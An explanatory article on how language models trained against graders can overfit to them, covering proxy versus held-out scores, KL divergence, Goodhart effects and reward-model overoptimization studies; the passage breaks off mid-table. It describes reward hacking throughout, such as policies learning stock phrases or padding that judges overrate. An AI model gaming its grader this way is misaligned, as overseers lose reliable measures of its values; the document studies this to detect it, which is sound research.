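# Held-out judges and gold-standard graders as tests of whether trained values are overfitted to their grader

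## How a model can learn its grader instead of the value

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by predicting text. Developers then train them further to shape how they behave. Part of this training is meant to teach values, such as telling the truth, treating people and political positions fairly, refusing to help with serious harm and not flattering the user. Behavior that expresses a norm like these is value-laden. Nobody can write such a norm as a formula, so developers rely on graders. A person or a second model scores the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent.

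A model's scores may rise because it has acquired the value, or because it has learned to produce what its particular grader happens to score highly. To tell which, researchers rescore the trained model's answers with graders that were not used in training.

### Training on a grader's scores

Researchers train the model with reinforcement learning and call it the policy. In each round, the policy writes several different answers to a prompt, which it can do because a language model picks each word partly at random. A grader scores every answer, and an update adjusts the policy's internal weights to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. Training repeats this round hundreds of times, and the policy can learn the value only through the scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and scientific questions this way in *Rubrics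 as Rewards*, with sixteen answers to each prompt and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, as the grader. Their update rule, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Graders come in three kinds. The first, a reward model, is a network trained on comparisons of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the reward model learned from these rankings to score an answer to a prompt with a single number. The difference between two answers' scores predicts the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. If one answer scores 1 higher, the model predicts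 that a rater would prefer it about 73% of the time.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. *Constitutional AI* (2022) brought such judges into value training. Instead of using human labels for harmfulness, it had a model pick the less harmful of two answers according to a written principle, then trained a reward model on those picks. A judge can score answers without further guidance, for example from 1 to 10, or it can use a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. In one version that Gunjal and colleagues tried, the judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets an "essential" criterion (weight 1.0) and an "optional" one (0.3) but misses an "important" one (0.7) gets 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65.

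Human raters are the remaining kind of grader. In principle they could score every answer, but reinforcement learning needs far too many scores for that, so people mostly supply the comparisons used to train a reward model or check the model after training.

Such training now targets values directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on synthetic but realistic conversations that target fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction). Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

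The training grader is the one whose scores the policy trains on, and a held-out grader is one whose scores are never used in training. If a study treats a held-out grader as its best available standard, that grader is the gold grader, though its verdicts can still be wrong. The training grader's score is called the proxy score because it stands in for the real target, and the gold grader's score is called the gold score. The grader gap is the proxy score minus a held-out grader's score on the same answers.

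### A judge with a weakness for one phrase

Suppose a company wants its model to be even-handed on political questions and trains it with an AI judge that marks answers out of 10. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Nobody at the company has noticed that the judge gives too much credit for the phrase "both sides have a point". One training prompt asks whether cities should adopt rent control. Fifteen of the model's sixteen answers are decent summaries of the debate, and each gets a 7. The sixteenth is thinner but contains the phrase, and it gets a 9. GRPO then rescales the scores, which puts the fifteen answers slightly below average, at −0.26, and the sixteenth far above it, at +3.87. The update pushes the model hard toward whatever set that answer apart, and over many prompts the phrase is what the rewarded answers have in common.

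The policy's earlier answers explained how rent control keeps current tenants in their homes, how it can discourage new building, and where the evidence is disputed. A few hundred rounds later, it replies that both sides have a point, that supporters care about tenants and opponents about housing supply, and that the answer depends on one's priorities. Three graders might mark the two kinds of answer as follows.

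| | Training judge | Second judge, from another company | A person who follows the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answer | 7: balanced, but could acknowledge both views more openly | 8: gives each side's main argument | 8: "I can see what each camp believes and why" |
| Late answer | 9: explicitly fair to both positions | 4: names two sides and argues for neither | 3: "Polite, and it told me nothing" |

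The grader gap is −1 on the early answer. On the late answer, it is 5 points against the second judge and 6 against the person. From the early answer to the late one, the training judge's score rose by 2 points, while the other graders' scores clearly fell.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a small model with a flawed grader. They added a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, trained the model on the total, and recorded the score without the bonus separately. In one run on medical questions, the bonus rewarded closing lines such as "feel free to ask". By about step 91, the model had begun to exploit the bonus. In runs like this one, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The finished model still scored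 44.4 on a medical benchmark, up from 42.8 before training, but the same training without the bonus reached 47.4. A model can therefore learn both its grader's quirk and some of the intended behavior in the same run.

Wang and colleagues found that the policy never learned to earn the bonus in two of their eight settings, which they attribute to how rarely it produced the feature to begin with. Training can reinforce a quirk only if the policy sometimes produces the pattern and the judge rewards it. For example, a judge that scores answers in Latin too highly would do no damage to a policy that never writes Latin. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied the rates at which these two things happen. The product was a better predictor of which flaw a policy would exploit first than the judge's error rate alone.

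Such a bias can also arise without anyone planting it. *Constitutional AI* reports that over-trained models could become too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or add stock lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to such prompts. The written principles were presumably meant partly to encourage kindness, but too much training reduced it to boilerplate.

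### How far a policy has moved

Goodhart's law covers all of these cases: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The invented judge's marks may track even-handedness quite well across ordinary answers, but they become less reliable when something selects for high marks. This can happen without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the policy's weights. With n = 16, the rent control prompt immediately returns the thin answer with the phrase.

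To measure how far such selection has moved a policy from its starting point, researchers use KL divergence. Take an answer from the trained policy, work out how many times more probable it is now than under the starting model, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The average over the trained policy's answers is the KL divergence:

KL = average of log [ probability under trained policy / probability under starting model ]

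With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy is at 0 nats, and one whose answers have all become about 2.7 times as probable is at 1. For best-of-n, the value is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on the same log ratio from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point and limit how much it exploited the reward model.

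KL divergence is a useful measure of optimization only within a single method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to overoptimize it. Overoptimization means training past the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

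### Prompts, graders and written standards

A standard precaution against overfitting in machine learning is to test a model on examples it did not train on. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, took their test prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. New prompts expose a policy that has memorized good answers to particular questions, but not one that has learned a phrase its grader rewards. When the invented model is asked a new question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, it opens with "both sides have a point", which here is plainly wrong, and the training judge still rewards it. The average proxy score is about as high on the new prompts as on the old ones, which looks like successful generalization. In a sense it is, since the habit did generalize, but the test cannot reveal the grader's quirk because the company used the same grader again.

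In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested it on prompts from a separate benchmark, using two judges. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, so a team using only that judge would have seen no reason to stop training. But the score from a stronger judge from a different developer peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined.

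The remedy is to hold out the grader as well. The choice of replacement matters, because a new grader can share the original's biases or have its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency toward answers from models in its own family. A second judge closely related to the policy may therefore be unreliable.

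The written standard is also separate from the rubrics and the grader used to apply it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's document on intended behavior. An AI grader reads the document and a short rubric for each of the 596 test prompts. One prompt instructs the model to reply only with a single haiku, and then a user asks for three; the rubric accepts only one haiku. When a score disagreed with a human label during validation, the researchers checked the rubric, the grader's reading of it and the human label, since any of them could be at fault.

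If the rubric for even-handedness contains the line "acknowledges merit in both positions", a second judge without the first one's weakness may still credit a stock phrase because it roughly matches that line. The gap between the judges' scores then closes, though the answer is as empty as before. Yang and colleagues point to the same danger in generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. Catching this requires a newly written standard, such as whether a supporter and an opponent of rent control would each recognize their own best argument in the answer.

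Studies often make several changes at once, to the prompts, the grader or the standard. When Jagadeesh and colleagues tested their model on held-out conversations of the same kind as the training data, it scored 0.607, against 0.406 for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. It also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which used different tasks and grading procedures. This wider test is much harder to pass by learning what a single judge rewards. But if a model fails it, the result alone doesn't show which change caused the failure.

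### No answer key

In mathematics, known answers offer a way out of this problem. Lyu and colleagues trained their policies on problems with whole-number answers, using an AI judge as the only source of reward. A simple rule also compared each final answer with the known one, but the result was hidden from the policy. Some judges accept the bare words "Thought process:" as a correct solution, and the rule would catch that error. Gunjal and colleagues treat such a check as a rubric with a single criterion, a match with the known answer, but even-handedness has no known answer to match.

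Judges of open-ended answers work without an answer key, and human experts do not supply one either. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) cites about 80% agreement among human experts on which of two chatbot answers is better, or whether they tie. Honesty is no easier to grade. A direct test would compare what a model states with what it believes, but Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to read off a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true.

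When the thing being graded is a value, a grader can only be checked against another grader. To test whether their clean score could be trusted, Wang and colleagues had two of their paper's authors mark a sample of answers using the same rubrics as the AI judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. The agreement is close, but the judge and both people were applying the same standard. Graders can also disagree without a policy exploiting them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model with each of five judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the results.

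Value overfitting is value-laden behavior that satisfies the training grader but not other competent graders of the same value. The other graders must be competent because, if the second judge marked down every answer that mentions tenants, the gap in scores on rent control would come from that judge's error. They must also grade the same value, because if the second judge scored answers for usefulness, its low mark might have nothing to do with fairness.

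Suppose the model passes, and both judges and a panel of readers give its answers an 8. This shows that these graders agree about these answers, but not why the model writes as it does. Ouyang and colleagues were similarly careful about InstructGPT, which they described as fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" at large. The model may have a settled disposition to be fair. It may also be reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its behavior according to its beliefs about what a grader rewards, and those beliefs may be accurate for most graders. A fair model and a reward-seeking one would behave differently when they expect no grader, or one with different tastes, but an ordinary set of test answers may contain no such case.

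## What a gap between two graders can mean in theory

A model can fail the comparison between graders for reasons unrelated to its values. If the training judge scores the model's answers much higher than a held-out judge does after training, there are at least five possible causes. The held-out judge may simply be stricter. The two judges may use their scales differently, so that the same improvement earns more points from one than from the other. Training may have selected answers that the training judge happened to score too high. Training may also have taught the model to exploit a systematic error, such as the judge giving credit for saying "both sides have a point". Or the judges may apply different interpretations of the value, and neither is wrong.

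Researchers can't separate these causes with a single measurement after training. They learn more by scoring checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training), because each cause should produce a different pattern as the training judge's score rises.

| Cause | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is stricter | Rises by the same amount | Constant, and already there before training |
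| The judges use their scales differently | Rises in a fixed proportion | Widens or narrows with real improvement |
| Training selected for random error | Rises by less, in a roughly fixed proportion | Widens steadily |
| Training exploited systematic error | Often rises, then levels off and falls | Widens faster late in training |
| The judges understand the value differently | Can move either way from the start | Concentrated on prompts where the two readings conflict |

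### Strictness and scale

Suppose two judges mark answers as fair or unfair, and a policy's score is the share of its answers that a judge marks as fair. Before training, the policy scores 0.60 with the training judge and 0.50 with the held-out judge. After training, it scores 0.85 and 0.60. The raw gap is now 0.25, and subtracting the 0.10 that existed before training leaves an excess of 0.15. Gao and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

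The excess looks like a sign of exploitation, but a difference in scale can produce all of it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, relate a judge's score to the true share of good answers:

judge's score = (s + f − 1) × true share + (1 − f)

Here s is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f is the share of bad answers that it fails. The term in the first brackets is the slope, or how much the judge's score changes for a given change in the true share of good answers. Suppose the training judge passes 90% of fair answers and fails 90% of unfair ones, while the held-out judge passes only 62% of the fair answers and fails only 70% of the unfair ones. Suppose also that the true share of fair answers rises from 62.5% to 93.75%.

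| | Slope | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Held-out judge | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

These are the same four scores as before, yet the policy has improved a great deal and exploited nothing.

Lee and colleagues run the equation backwards to recover the true share, estimating s and f from answers that people have also labeled. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labeled answers to narrow the result to a range of 0.1. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, correct for offset and scale together without such labels:

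regret gap = proxy gain − α × held-out gain

The factor α converts the held-out judge's points into the training judge's. If α is 1, the regret gap in the example is 0.25 − 0.10, the same excess of 0.15. But the training judge's slope is 2.5 times the held-out judge's, and with α at 2.5 the gap is zero. Sahoo and Shenk estimate α from the first tenth of training, assuming the two scores still move together then. If the policy starts exploiting its judge during that period, the exploitation raises the estimate of α, and the regret gap understates the exploitation.

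A falling held-out score is stronger evidence of overfitting than a widening gap. As long as a judge is better than chance and its error rates stay fixed, its slope is positive, so its score can't fall while the true share rises, even if the judge is strict or its scale is flat.

This argument is weak because it assumes fixed error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured them separately for different models. On biology questions, one judge had a slope of 0.53 on one model's answers and only 0.18 on another's. In one such comparison, applying a single correction to both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. Training in effect turns a policy into a different model. If the policy's new style leads the held-out judge to pass only 50% of fair answers instead of 62%, that judge's score in the example drops to 0.49,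 even though fair answers have become far more common. Human labels therefore need to cover the trained policy's answers as well as the original ones.

A held-out score can also mislead by staying flat while the model gets worse. Sahoo and Shenk trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. They also recorded a correctness score that they didn't use in training, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. That score stayed near zero throughout. But on a separate test, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model's padded responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. The correctness score could not distinguish guessing from never answering, since both average about zero.

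### Selection for random error

The next cause needs no difference in strictness or scale. Suppose that an answer's proxy score is its gold score X plus a random error Z. Anything that selects for high proxy scores will favor good answers, but it will also favor answers that the judge happened to overrate. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the result:

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

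Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out scores are, and both gains are measured from the average before selection. The formula is exact if X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). It is also approximately right for any independent error within narrow bounds, as long as X is normal.

In the normal case, the proof starts from the best prediction of one jointly normal quantity from another, which is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Here the predictor is X + Z. Its covariance with X is Var(X), because the error Z is independent of X, and its variance is Var(X) + Var(Z), so the slope is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

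When quality and luck have equal variances, each accounts on average for half of a high proxy score, so a proxy gain of 2 yields an expected gold gain of 1. The gap of 1 arises without any exploitation of the proxy, and it grows as selection gets stronger. If both variances are 1, best-of-16 sampling raises the average proxy score by about 2.5 and the average gold score by about 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises them by about 4.6 and 2.3.

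This mechanism alone cannot make the gold score fall. The fraction in the formula lies between 0 and 1, and it is above 0 whenever the answers differ in quality. If the error has nine times the variance of the quality, a proxy gain of 2 still brings an expected gold gain of 0.2. Gao and colleagues did eventually see gold scores fall in their experiments, so they concluded that either the errors violated these assumptions or something else caused the fall.

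Best-of-n can select an answer that the judge overrated by chance. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn only patterns that recur, so the overrating has to come from recurring features that the judge rewards too much. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favor long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer then raises its proxy score without changing its gold score.

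The gold score can also stop rising because the reward model has seen too few comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as a choice among answers with normally distributed quality, guided by M comparisons and limited to a KL divergence of K. They prove that the expected gold gain can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

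where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 would lift the ceiling only from about 3.9 standard deviations to 4.9. A proxy score that keeps rising beyond that point opens a gap even if the policy has found no flaw to exploit.

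Average scores alone can't distinguish selection for random error from a difference in scale, because both make the held-out score rise in fixed proportion to the training judge's score. Researchers can separate the two by having both judges score ordinary answers, not selected with the training judge, from several models of differing quality. Random errors largely cancel in each model's average, while a difference in scale remains.

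### Heavy tails

The noise formula assumes that errors are roughly normal, so huge ones almost never happen. If errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are still rare but far more common. When a judge with heavy-tailed errors gives an answer an extreme mark, the most likely explanation is a single huge error, and the answer is probably ordinary.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how stricter selection on a measure affects quality under different kinds of independent error. If quality and error are both normally distributed, quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If quality instead has an upper limit, it levels off when the error is exponentially distributed, but when the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, quality rises and then falls back to its level before any selection. A high initial correlation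 between the measure and the goal offers little protection. By the paper's rule of thumb for such cases, even with a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive.

Selecting answers for high marks from a judge can't push expected quality below its starting level if the judge's errors are independent of quality, because a better answer needs a smaller error in its favor to reach a given mark. So if a reliable gold score falls below its starting level, the judge's errors must be related to the quality of the answers.

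*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's answers triggers a freak score of 10,000. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand raises its average proxy score by about 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because 999 answers in every thousand are no different from before, and the true quality of its answers has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, though they don't claim that training would find it.

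They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. A deliberate search for high-scoring text didn't change that conclusion. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. An AI judge that marks out of 10 is safe from this failure because its errors can't exceed the length of its scale.

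### Errors that depend on the answer

Since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues attribute the falling gold scores in Gao's experiments to a failure of the formula's other assumption, that errors are independent of quality. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, so the judge has no overall bias toward good or bad answers. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores clearly good and clearly bad answers perfectly, but its errors on middling answers (within one standard deviation of the average) have a standard deviation of 2. The average quality is about 0.74 among answers with a proxy score above 1, but only about 0.34 among those with a score above 3, because very few answers have a quality above 3 and most that score that high are middling ones the judge overrated.

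Dependence alone doesn't produce a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the noise formula to normal errors that are correlated with quality:

expected gold gain = proxy gain × (Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z))

The numerator of this fraction is the covariance between the gold and proxy scores. It is negative only if the two scores already tended to move in opposite directions before training, and nobody would knowingly choose such a proxy. For a gold score to rise and then fall, the relation between the two scores has to change as training changes the policy.

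A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a systematic error brings this about. A model can give three answers, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward by a small margin. The starting model gives each of the first two answers 49.5% of the time and the third 1% of the time. The table shows the best policy for this reward as the KL penalty gets weaker.

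| Weight of KL penalty | Share of the worst answer | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, the policy mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer is almost gone, the policy can earn more reward only by giving the worst answer more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats long-windedness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as different strategies for exploiting an imperfect reward in this way.

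### A correlation that breaks down

Under the starting model in this example, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.94, so anyone checking the reward on ordinary answers would have approved of it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this situation. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the starting policy. This is a stricter condition than overoptimization. At a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy in the table is past its peak and so overoptimized, but it is not reward hacking because it is still better than the starting model.

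One of their test cases is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence everyone else. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short travel times when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving quickly while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much true improvement a proxy gain guarantees:

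true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores, and r is the initial correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of how many times more probable each answer has become, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. At a penalty weight of 0.05 in the table, χ² is about 0.8, and the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.6 standard deviations (the actual gain is 0.8). At 0.005, the worst answer has become 52 times more probable and χ² is about 27. The subtracted term now exceeds the proxy gain, so the formula no longer guarantees a true gain.

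In their language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it from 16.37 to 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Researchers comparing two judges can estimate r by having both score the starting policy's answers. The guarantee then covers only the held-out judge's score.

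### Two readings of one value

Everything so far assumes that both graders are meant to measure the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even the labels researchers treat as true may differ from what people intend, and that their experiments do not address this problem.

Suppose one judge scores even-handedness by whether each side gets equal space, and another by whether each side gets space in proportion to its evidence. The two mostly agree on rent control, where much of the evidence is disputed, but disagree on whether vaccines cause autism. A policy trained with the first judge learns to give both sides equal space on every question, so the second judge's score for the vaccine answers falls from the first rounds of training. The answers do get worse by the second judge's definition, but the policy has learned the first judge's definition of even-handedness and hasn't exploited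 an error in its scoring.

A falling held-out score can't show whether the model exploited the training judge or the two judges define even-handedness differently. To find out, researchers could ask several unrelated judges to grade the same answers strictly for equal space, which is the training judge's standard. If these judges also give high scores, the original two differ on what even-handedness means, and more grading won't settle that. If they give low scores, perhaps because "both sides have a point" gives neither side any real space, then the training judge misapplied its own standard.

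## Reward-model experiments with an artificial gold standard

Each of these causes produces a different curve, but plotting the curves requires many held-out scores from every stage of training, and human graders are too slow and expensive to provide that many. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used a second reward model as the held-out grader instead, and others soon copied the design. The models they trained are now several generations old, and work from 2026 has revised some of the results.

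### Preference data split in half

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) adapted the usual split between training and test data. Their crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. The researchers split these comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model's scores and used the other only to score the policy's answers.

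The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the training grader's scores higher. The early agreement counts against a difference in strictness or scale as the cause, since that would have shown up from the beginning. Bai and colleagues thought the policy was probably exploiting the reward model it was trained on, and that this probably gets easier as scores rise.

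They repeated the test with policies and held-out reward models in the same seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Larger reward models were more robust. When each policy trained on a reward model of its own size, those trained on small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest held-out model.

Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy hasn't changed, so a small change of size ε raises it by an amount proportional to ε². There is no reason to expect the reward to be at a maximum or minimum there, so its change is proportional to ε, and therefore to the square root of the KL divergence. Later studies plot their curves against this square root for the same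 reason.

Bai and colleagues note that the two reward models in the split-half test may have "correlated robustness failures". If crowdworkers slightly favored answers containing "both sides have a point", both halves of the data would contain that preference, both reward models would learn it, and a policy that overused the phrase would gain on both scores. The test can catch errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but almost none that come from how the comparisons were collected. Close agreement between the two models up to 150,000 samples therefore doesn't show that the policy had exploited no errors by then.

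### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters altogether. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers to prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was marked as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these artificial comparisons, set aside a tenth for checking, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Each proxy learned from the gold model's preferences as an ordinary reward model learns from those of human labelers, but the gold model could score any answer at almost no cost.

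They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way. In both cases it rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

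The starting policy scores 0, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and b measures how strongly overoptimization lowers it.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, so a good fit is less impressive than it looks. For best-of-n, however, they chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still predicted the gold scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold at the very start of training.

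The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b exp(a/b − 1).

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n (round numbers chosen for illustration), the peak is at d = 2.5. This corresponds to 6.25 nats, close to the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000.

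| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.250 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is flat near the top. Sampling 100 answers already achieves 94% of the possible gain, and sampling 60,000 leaves the gold score only 0.09 below its peak. The gold score would return to 0 only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n can overoptimize, but in this example the loss stays small at any practical n.

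Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and its constants are fitted separately. For example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.5 when d = 7.4 (about 55 nats), returns to 0 at d = 20, and is negative beyond that. The peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and doubles its height, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training.

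The formulas also help interpret a grader gap. Proxy scores in these experiments rose roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fitted them well. Suppose the proxy score in the best-of-n example is 1.2 × d. When the gold score peaks at 1.25, the proxy score is 3.0, so the gap is 1.75. Of this, 0.5 comes from the difference between the slopes 1.2 and 1, which Gao and colleagues attribute to selection for noise. The other 1.25 comes from the b term, which they attribute mostly to the reward model failing on answers unlike those it learned from. The gap widens all the way up to the peak, while the policy is still improving.

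### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, the constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fit every proxy size, and only b changed. This regularity let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

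The amount of data mattered just as much. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, and this threshold was about the same for large and small proxies. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. On held-out comparisons, where guessing gives an error of 0.693, proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons had an error of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the constants followed no clear pattern.

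Policy size made little difference to overoptimization when Gao and colleagues compared a policy of 6 billion parameters with their usual one of 1.2 billion. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and had less to gain, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find its grader's flaws sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were small by current standards.

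The widely used KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. Its effect on the gold score was similar to that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Retraining the reward model partway through is a more promising remedy. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week, using fresh human comparisons of their latest policies' answers. Under Gao's formula, covering a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the gold score. In the example above, using four stages instead of one would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 1.5 to 3.5. This assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Retraining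 also does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from noise.

### Several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, several together should be harder for a policy to exploit than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a version of Gao's design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their largest proxy had 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained from the same pretrained base on the same comparisons. The proxies differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the part that outputs the score.

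They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below applies each method to invented scores for two answers about rent control, with half the variance subtracted in the third.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
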